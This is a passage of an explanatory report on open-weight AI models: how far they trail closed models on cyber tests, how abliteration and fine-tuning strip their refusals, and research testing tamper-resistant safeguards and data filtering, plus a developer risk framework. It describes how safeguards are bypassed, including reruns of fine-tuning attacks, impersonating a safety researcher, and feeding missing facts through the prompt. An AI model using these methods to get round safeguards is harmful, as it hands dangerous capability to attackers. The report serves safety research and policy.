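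Models run with the same token limit can differ widely in cost. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full 100-million-token run of The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro. V4 Pro's average result was below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models even when it came out, so the extra attempts would help only if V4 Pro sometimes got much further than its average.

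Hosting matters most for tests of safeguards. CAISI did not use Z.ai's own service, and it warns that results there might differ. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service, with step-by-step reasoning on and a filter active. Agarwal also tested the official weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. Both setups are realistic, but comparing them cannot isolate the filter's effect, because the host and the reasoning setting changed too.

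Agent software can reverse the ranking of open and closed models. A Security, an Israeli company, used each model to run its own four-part hacking system and gave every model the same 100 leads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, and that both matched or beat all five closed models. Each test environment had 14 flaws, so 93% is 13 flaws and 86% is 12, and very few flaws decided the ranking. The supplied leads may also have reduced the need for long-term planning, at which Irregular found open models weaker.

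### What "months behind the frontier" measures

Both institutes use test scores to estimate how many months an open model is behind closed ones. They find an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the new open one, then count the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on cyber tests as Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was four months behind.

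Finding the match is harder when models have taken different tests. CAISI uses a statistical method from school and psychological testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

***p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))**

- *p* = the chance that the model solves the task
- *θ* = the model's capability
- *δ* = the task's difficulty

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability, *θ*. CAISI converts *θ* to a points scale on which 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten. In May 2026 it scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

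The estimated lag depends on which skills the evaluator includes. CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind after giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. AISI tested it on 70 short cyber tasks and put it five months behind. Both figures can be right because they cover different sets of skills. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a third figure, from Mozilla.

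In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models in cyber capabilities. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lower end of the 2026 estimate comes from the short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched the best models of four months earlier at every difficulty level. The upper end comes from The Last Ones, a simulated network in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the simulated-network comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

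AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the short tasks. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

A lag also measures only how long open models took to reach a level that closed models had already passed, and the next step may take more or less time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jumps. If an open model first matched Mythos Preview in January 2027, the lag at that level would be nine months, even though the lag AISI measured in June was as short as four months.

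The number matters politically because some people in Washington see the American lead as the time available for slowing down AI development safely. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody had a clear answer and argues that perceived threats drive decisions about slowing down more than benchmarks do.

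### Why a lag does not settle the risk

The institutes measured capability with the American models' filters off, but the public can use those models only with the filters on. The lag therefore reflects what the models can do, which may differ greatly from what an attacker can get them to do.

An open model can be more useful to an attacker than a more capable closed model with filters. Suppose a closed model scores 76% on a hacking test without filters, but a determined attacker can get only enough help through the filters to score 20%. An open model that scores 32% would be more useful to that attacker. The 20% is invented, and the real figure could be much higher if the attacker finds a good jailbreak. CAISI measured part of the filters' effect by running the public versions of American models on ten ExploitBench tasks and counting how many messages passed before the model refused or a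 filter blocked it. A fuller test would score what an attacker achieves against a closed model's filters over many attempts, and compare that with what the attacker achieves using a modified open model.

AISI also treats the lag as time for organisations with access to the best closed models to find and repair flaws before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. Four months is of little use, though, to a company that takes a year to install security updates.

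Attackers still need a lot of hardware to run the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even in the official four-bit format. Holding them would take at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while gpt-oss-120b can run on one. However, an attacker can rent that hardware, and smaller models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash do well on some tasks.

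Defenders use open models too. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face used them to fend off the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. AISI also lists benefits such as private hosting and a model that no provider can change or withdraw. A short lag gives these users a better model sooner, though it can hurt a company that is unprepared.

Moonshot has since adopted its own standard, saying it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. On Moonshot's own cyber test, which nobody had independently verified, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these restrictions.

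If the frontier includes closed models, an open model can meet this standard and still become the best hacking model that anyone can run without filters. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor on the test even after the reduction.

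## Modified copies and safeguards meant to survive modification

Moonshot tried to limit what Kimi K3.1 Pro can do, and not just what it will agree to do, by leaving cyber-related data out of its training. Developers of open-weight models have good reason to try this, because people have published thousands of copies of such models with the refusals removed.

### Altered copies in circulation

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested altered versions of models from Meta, Google and other developers. The altered models responded to requests involving biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, an Irish Times article on the newspaper's findings. The Financial Times also removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Google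 called the problem a known challenge for all open models and said it tests its own rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment.

Most of these copies are made by abliteration, a technique for removing a model's refusals. It used to take an expert, but free software now automates it. The developer of one such program told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He also claimed to have removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

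Other counts are larger. Hugging Face lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The article cites the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, for the finding that abliterated models outnumber those altered by other methods on the site. By late September 2026, Hugging Face had more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

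The 29,000 figure covers anything an uploader advertises this way, whatever the method and whether or not it worked. One altered model can also appear in several repositories, for example in different file formats. None of the figures is a count of users, because someone can download a model five times, or download it once and never run it.

The 29,000 figure comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that also tested how altered models respond. Its July 2026 report, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, covered 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts. Two abliterated models, whose refusal behavior had been removed, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The group called its results a conservative floor because it had asked only single questions in English.

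In a larger edition in October, the group tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. It gave the models 627 requests for information that a terrorist planning an attack would need. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and 2 passed. All 13 abliterated models failed.

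A model fails if it gives one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scores below 90 out of 100. It can therefore fail while refusing almost everything. Three in five models failed. The scores, unlike the count of 13 failures, show how much less safe the altered models were. CBS News reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as Meta published it and about 3 after abliteration.

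Unmodified open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones, so an evaluator who tested models only as published would have found nothing unusual about open weights. Ordinary refusals were also easy to get around by prompting. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for users who claimed to be safety researchers.

### Evidence of actual harm

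Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it. The group found one case of extremist use, in which a self-described Nazi removed a model's safeguards and sold access to the modified model as a chatbot. It found no other evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models.

In its July statement, the group said its tracker had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant in terrorism, extremism or mass violence, with links to more than 70 deaths. But the statement doesn't specify how many of these cases involved an altered model, and many could have involved popular chatbots with their safeguards in place.

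WXXI News describes the other evidence as anecdotal. Someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended abliteration software to another who wanted help with scam calls. Neither example shows that an altered model contributed to an attack or a successful fraud. That is weak reassurance, because people run these models on their own computers, where no developer can see what they ask.

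The harm is much better documented for image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. An image model produces the illegal material directly, but someone who gets weapons advice from a language model still has to obtain materials, carry out the work and avoid arrest. The number of modified language models is therefore a weaker indication of how much harm they cause.

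Altered models also have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, mentions cybersecurity research, and an NCITE scientist suggests that police could use them to simulate attacks.

### The safety gap

Developers can estimate before release how dangerous such a copy would be. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the "safety gap" as the difference in a model's effective dangerous capability with and without its safeguards. Effective dangerous capability is the ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests.

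A direct measurement would need a set of truly dangerous questions with expert answers. The researchers knew of no such set, and publishing one would itself be risky. They instead multiplied two separate measurements:

***E* = *a* × *c***

- *E* = effective dangerous capability
- *a* = accuracy on the WMDP multiple-choice questions, which are harmless in themselves
- *c* = the share of openly dangerous requests with which the model complies

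The safety gap is *E* after removing the safeguards minus *E* before. For biology, the researchers measured *c* with 283 questions about biological weapons. To keep refusals from lowering *a*, they took the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would have refused to reply.

Researchers tested five Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, before and after removing their safeguards. Accuracy on biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered models complied with up to 95%.

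If the smallest and largest models both complied with 95% of requests after losing their safeguards, *E* would be about 0.52 for the smallest (0.55 × 0.95) and 0.81 for the largest (0.85 × 0.95). With safeguards in place, *E* was below 0.05 for every model except the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, which refused less often than the others. The gap between *E* with and without safeguards therefore widened with size. Larger models knew more but also refused more reliably, so tests of the original models showed almost no increase in risk with size. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights.

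The formula probably understates how much size matters. A model that guessed at every question would still have an accuracy of 25%, so full compliance would give it an *E* of 0.25. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, raw accuracy rises by only about half, but accuracy above chance doubles, from 30 points to 60. But the researchers acknowledge that the method may overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

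A narrow gap does not always mean that a model is safe, either. Llama 3.3's gap would be wider if the original model refused more often, but the narrower gap makes neither version safer. A developer should therefore report both values of *E* as well as the difference.

The researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning and by abliteration. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples lowered the models' accuracy on harmless trivia questions by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models. Abliteration had almost no effect on accuracy. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning could therefore underestimate how useful an altered model would be. The researchers could not abliterate the 405-billion-parameter model with their equipment, so its result comes from fine-tuning alone.

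### How small changes overturned claims of durability

None of these models had safeguards designed to survive modification. Researchers have proposed several such safeguards, and developers would like to rely on them, but it is hard to test whether they last. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) showed this by repeating the tests of two of them.

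One was Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning. Its developers had reported that it resisted up to 5,000 training steps in tests with 28 simulated attackers. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced the method, calls it the first to be robust "under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". The other was RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal processing of harmful material into noise. Its developers reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

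Qi and colleagues tested the protected models that the developers had published. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which both methods were meant to resist.

| Change to the test | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffling the training examples and running each attack five times | The best run of each TAR attack raised accuracy on hazardous biology from about 25% to over 60%, close to the level before TAR. At two of the settings tested, the best RepNoise runs were about as harmful as an unprotected model |
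| Using a standard public training program instead of the developers' own | Attacks on both methods succeeded more consistently |
| Adjusting how the size of the training updates varied over the run | An attack on TAR that had sometimes failed became reliable |
| Asking questions in the model's usual chat format, with no training at all | An early version of TAR scored above 45% instead of about 25% |

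The developers had not misreported anything. Their results fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found, but a single result doesn't show that range. The original RepNoise test always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating it would have given the same result every time. An attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the most dangerous model.

Qi and colleagues also looked at why TAR stopped some attacks. In those attacks, the first few weight updates were so large that they seem to have damaged the model. Smaller early updates avoided the damage. TAR had made one way of training unstable, which is much weaker protection than removing the knowledge.

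The developers released a second version of TAR that no longer failed when the chat format changed, but it often produced nonsense in response to ordinary biology questions such as "What is microbiology?". Both versions had also lost a lot of general ability. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored 74.4%, the first TAR version 1.5% and the second 4.8%. On one benchmark of general harmful requests, the second version complied 18.8% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the original model. A test of weapons knowledge alone would not have revealed these problems.

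Qi and colleagues suggest describing a safeguard's durability the way safe-makers rate safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or unusual tools. A similar rating for a model's safeguard could specify the permitted modifications and how thoroughly the evaluators had searched among them.

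Hossain and colleagues later searched more widely, with 40 trials for each model and attack. *TamperTest*, also from 2026, measures a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, and condenses the results into one score. It can therefore distinguish a safeguard that fails after 10 steps from one that fails after 900, whereas both models would look equally unsafe if tested only before fine-tuning and at step 1,000.

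*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even a thorough fine-tuning test is incomplete, because someone who runs a model privately can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources, without changing the weights. Most durability tests have left out some of these easier attacks.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Methods like TAR start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge and try to suppress it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) instead describes models trained without most of that knowledge. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, built several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in which documents the team had removed from the training data.

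The filter first searched every document for key terms taken from 24,453 biology papers on subjects related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed immediately. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, then read the rest and judged whether each was really about a dangerous subject. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

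The team tried a strong and a weak version. The strong version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.36% from a final phase that used higher-quality text. The weak version differed only in the final phase, where it used both stages and removed 4.96%. Both versions discarded many harmless documents, because the team preferred this to letting dangerous ones through.

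O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on hazardous biology, using the WMDP questions. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, almost twice the score from random guessing, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. This left 868 questions. In a second version of the test, with 1,076 questions, the model rated each possible answer separately and could not compare them.

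The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and scored above chance but below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. The team saw no loss of ability on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading, although the filtered models were trained on fewer scientific documents.

The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 biology papers in two passes, which took about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, and Che and colleagues undid most of the safeguards they tested within 16. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid a competing safeguard called circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

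However, filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and included the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous topics, prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

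O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right text can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is less convincing for harder tasks, such as combining findings from twenty papers or explaining why an experiment failed, than for their own questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the summary. OpenAI had found that web browsing substantially raised scores on biology tests.

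### Where filtering is likely to work

The Deep Ignorance models were small, worked only with text, and lacked the usual training to follow instructions. The team stopped training the unfiltered model once it scored 50% on the standard WMDP test, so even that model knew much less than a leading model. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related material that the filter left in.

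Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow scientific topic or a general behaviour such as toxic language. They also cite OpenAI's gpt-oss, where filtering appeared to make little difference. The reasons are hard to determine because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how they chose it.

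O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for knowledge than for behaviour. A model can learn a laboratory technique only from the few documents that describe it, so removing them works. Insults and willingness to obey don't depend on any particular document. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago similarly warned in The Irish Times that filtered models could be too "naive" to notice when someone was using them for malicious purposes.

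That concern matters more when a company offers a closed or filtered model as a public chatbot, where refusals still provide some protection, than when someone downloads a model and can remove its ability to refuse.

Filtering training data is harder for cyber offence than for biology, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. A developer could remove most papers on enhancing viruses and still have a good general assistant, but removing everything about software flaws would make the model worse at writing secure code. Moonshot's restrictions on Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data lowered the model's score on the company's own cyber test by less than ten percentage points.

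### Resistance as a cost to the attacker

Researchers usually give a safeguard's durability in training steps, but steps vary in size. Each step in O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 16 passages of text, while some of the attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated used 64. A step also takes far more computation on a model with 405 billion weights than on one with 7 billion. Abliteration involves no training steps, so a step count can't measure how well a safeguard resists it.

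Money is a better common unit, as long as it covers everything the attacker needs:

***C* = *D* + *L* + (*n* × *g* × *p*)**

- *C* = the total cost of the attack
- *D* = the cost of the training data
- *L* = the cost of skilled labour
- *n* = the number of training runs
- *g* = the processor-hours for each run
- *p* = the price of a processor-hour

The attack on the Deep Ignorance models took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or 34 processor-hours. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps cost about $200, which implies roughly $6 per processor-hour. Data costs much more. The WMDP datasets and tests together cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good data for such an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

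If the data costs $20,000 and the attacker already has the skill, one run brings the total to about $20,200, and twenty runs with different settings bring it to about $24,000. Doubling the number of steps a safeguard can withstand would add $200 to the cost of a single run, while keeping good training data out of the attacker's hands would add $20,000. The attackers in these tests got the data for free, so the number of steps they needed leaves out what might be the largest cost.

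These figures are rough. The $200 covered an attack that the filtered models resisted, so breaking them by the same method would cost more. Another method might cost less, especially one that puts the missing information in the prompt. The papers in the WMDP collection are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous data, which would probably be harder to obtain. Nobody has measured how much harder, or how good the data would need to be.

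Fine-tuning a model well takes engineering experience, but AI agents increasingly do this kind of work, so the cost of labour is likely to fall. According to the essay, an attacker with a capable agent may need little expertise, which would leave money as the main barrier.

Computing also becomes cheaper every year. The essay cites estimates from the research group Epoch that each year the same money buys about 1.4 times as much computing power, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these make the same result about 4.2 times cheaper each year. Over three years, costs would fall by a factor of 2.7 from hardware alone (1.4³), or 74 from both (4.2³). To keep the cost of an attack above $10,000 for three years, a safeguard would have to cost $27,000 to break today if only hardware improves, or $740,000 if algorithms improve too.

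The second figure may be too pessimistic, because Epoch's estimate is about training models to a given level of performance, and better algorithms may not reduce the cost of a particular fine-tuning attack at the same rate. But even $27,000 is over a hundred times the $200 of computing that the Deep Ignorance models are known to have withstood.

Larger models might be harder to attack. The essay describes this with a simple formula:

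***C* = *C*₀ × (*N* / *N*₀)ᵏ**

Here, *C*₀ is the computing cost of breaking a safeguard on a model with *N*₀ weights, *N* is the size of the larger model, and *k* determines how quickly the cost rises with size. If breaking a 7-billion-weight model costs $200 and *k* is 1, breaking a 700-billion-weight model costs $20,000, which is short of the lower target. If *k* is 0.5, it costs $2,000. The essay reports finding no published measurement of *k* for any safeguard. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make *k* smaller, so developers should not assume that a safeguard tested on a small model will be harder to break on a larger one.

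A high cost also deters only some attackers. The essay notes that another $10,000 would hardly deter a group able to pay for laboratory work on a biological weapon. The cost is most likely to deter people with little money, but they don't need to break the safeguard themselves if someone else has already published a copy of the model with the safeguard broken.

Most people get abliterated models today by downloading a copy someone else has modified. If one group spends $24,000 on an attack and a thousand people download the result, that is $24 per download, and the downloaders pay none of it. Defeating a safeguard on an open-weight model therefore has to be too expensive for the best-funded group that would modify the model and share it, even if that group means no harm, like the biology company in METR's review of gpt-oss.

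## A risk framework written for open-weight models

In 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for developers who plan to let anyone download and modify their models. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai develops the GLM models. The framework covers only open-weight models whose capabilities in dangerous areas approach or match those of the best available models, so that ordinary open projects don't face the same demands.

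The framework is voluntary. It recommends measures to developers, hosting sites and others, but sets no penalties, creates no body to check compliance and includes no promise by Z.ai to follow it. Like NIST's, its advice could become binding in California if a large developer adopted it in the framework that SB 53 requires.

The framework for open-weight models is a companion to the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2026. Framework 2.0 sets "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a model needs stronger protections. Many of its measures rely on the developer being able to control access, monitor use or reverse a release. The companion follows the same six stages, from identifying risks to governance, but replaces the steps that rely on those abilities.

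Concordia AI and Z.ai call their work the first comprehensive, evidence-based foundation for weighing openness against safety. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report, had already proposed releasing weights in tiers according to demonstrated safety and context. Concordia AI and Z.ai add to this by applying the idea throughout a full risk-management process.

### Four dimensions and four kinds of actor

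The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses four dimensions to decide how much risk a release creates and how much is too much:

- **Deployment environment (*E*).** Where and how people use the model, under what rules and with what oversight. With open weights, this could be a hospital, a bank or a private computer.
- **Threat source (*T*).** Who or what could trigger harm, including attackers, careless users and the model's own misaligned behaviour.
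- **Enabling capability (*C*).** What the model can do without added safeguards, especially the skills that an attacker most needs and lacks.
- **Societal resilience (*R*).** How well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because DNA suppliers check their orders for dangerous sequences.

A release crosses the threshold when *E*, *T* and *C* together create more risk than *R* can absorb. Developers judge the four dimensions together, without a formula or a separate test for each. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a society with good defences but not in one without them. This threshold is difficult to apply to open weights because a developer cannot limit their release to societies with good defences.

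The framework divides the people who might misuse a model into four tiers:

- **Ordinary users** don't change the weights. They rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools.
- **Skilled developers** can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public software.
- **Professional teams** can fine-tune all of a model's weights and build agent software around it.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to the developer's.

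Concordia AI and Z.ai stress that the tiers interact, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users. But they think misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, since these models take so much hardware to run and modify. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion weights, according to its model card on Hugging Face. At eight bits per weight, it would need at least ten processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Ordinary users don't need that hardware if someone else hosts a modified copy.

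### Why an open model crosses the threshold sooner

Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that an open model should count as too dangerous at a lower level of capability when released than a closed model when deployed. A closed model's filters and monitoring reduce some of the risk. An open model reaches all four tiers at once without those controls, and some recipients can make it more capable. Developers should therefore estimate what capabilities a well-resourced actor could get from the weights.

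Z.ai's own models show how large that difference can be. GLM-5.3 scores 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, although both have the same base model. Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of general text. CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 only as released, so its result did not reflect the 30 points that more post-training could add. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff, data and computing power, but the top tier describes an actor with those resources.

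Concordia AI and Z.ai don't specify how much lower the threshold should be for open models, or exactly which score to compare with it. Suppose the threshold for closed models is 60, and an open model scores 40 as released and 65 after fine-tuning. A developer that has run the fine-tuning test can compare 65 with 60. One that hasn't could compare 40 with a lower threshold, such as 35. Comparing 65 with 35 would count the effect of fine-tuning twice. A threshold somewhat below 60 might still make sense for the fine-tuned score, because nobody can monitor or block the people who use an open model.

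### What developers should test

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* tells developers to estimate, before training, how much more dangerous a model of the planned size would be without its safeguards. Before release, they should simulate tampering, including malicious fine-tuning and edits to the model's weights and activations. Concordia AI and Z.ai call worst-case capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". This is clearer than the European Code, which mentions fine-tuning attacks only as an example.

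They also want developers to test safeguards against a wider range of changes, including pruning, quantization (storing the weights less precisely), merging the model with another, and distillation (training a second model on the first one's answers). Many of these changes are routine. Hugging Face lists 37 quantized versions of GLM-5.3, presumably made mostly to save memory. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so these tests can also reveal risks to users who mean no harm.

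Auditors need full access to the weights and internal states before release, while an audit can still inform the decision. The guidance also calls for re-testing after a material change to the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or release mode. A change in release mode includes a company deciding to publish the weights of a model it has sold through an API.

Developers should also compare the model with existing tools and models to estimate its marginal risk. How thoroughly they test it then depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and a third-party audit. A model at the same level needs standardized tests, and one well below needs only lighter measures.

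GLM-5.3 shows how hard it can be to place a model on this scale. These are some of the cyber results that Z.ai published in the model card:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building browser exploits) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved within six hours, of 869) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

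On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 beats the closed models and would need the most intensive testing. But it attempted each of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks only once, and its lead over Fable 5 is about 11 tasks, which could easily be chance. On the two exploit tests, it is well behind the closed models and might qualify for lighter testing, even though it more than doubled the previous GLM model's score.

A comparison with closed models also changes whenever those models improve. An open model that is "well below the frontier" in 2027 could be more dangerous than the best closed model of 2026. The fixed red lines should rule out such a model, but only if the developer tests it well enough to find that it crosses them.

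### Green, yellow and red zones

Developers use the results to place a model in one of three zones in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including from uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned copies | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with protections by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict the release or carry it out in stages |
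| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend the release and re-evaluate |

The yellow zone changes most from Framework 2.0. A green model needs few controls however a company releases it, and a company should not release a red model at all. For yellow-zone models, Framework 2.0 relies on checking customers' identities, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing how people use the model. A developer that runs a closed model can do all three, but it loses these controls when it publishes the weights.

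Safety training is the only safeguard that stays with the weights, and an attacker can undo it with a small number of harmful examples. Other researchers have found that the attacker can get the model to write those examples. The developer therefore has to act before release, for instance by filtering the training data. A newer idea is to confine a dangerous skill to a separate part of the model and withhold that part, though researchers have demonstrated this only on a small scale.

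The developer can also delay or limit access. It can let vetted researchers study the model, offer downloads to approved users, or sell access through an API while it decides whether to publish the weights. Hosting platforms could add their own identity checks, but restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. A developer that later discovers that a published model belongs in the red zone has to rely on platforms, defenders and other developers to limit the damage.

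### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the model card, Z.ai calls the model's cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. Both accounts can be true if the training worked better than Z.ai planned.

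Concordia AI and Z.ai cite this release as their example of staging. They say vetted security partners evaluated the model first, broader access and the API followed, and the weights came last. In its announcement, quoted in an article that traeai reposted, Z.ai also described selected partners evaluating the model first "in controlled settings". However, SemiAnalysis, citing Z.ai's launch post and documentation, lists the API, a coding subscription and a product called ZCode as the initial ways to get access. It also mentions an independent benchmark score dated 18 August, so people outside the partner group seem to have had access within four days of the announcement, though the partners may have started before it.

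Z.ai released the weights about two weeks later, as it had promised. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, and have set no fixed end date for this requirement.

Two weeks are ten business days, half of what the European Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. It is also unclear what the evaluators tested. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security groups, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. This work confirms that the model is capable and lets defenders repair the flaws, but it does not measure how well the model's refusals hold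 or what a modified copy could do.

The model card gives results for 16 benchmarks, often with detailed settings such as time limits and blocked websites. It reports nothing on refusals, jailbreaks or tampering, so readers cannot tell whether the two weeks made the model safer. Concordia AI and Z.ai write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But their source is Z.ai's post of 14 August, when the company could only have been describing a plan.

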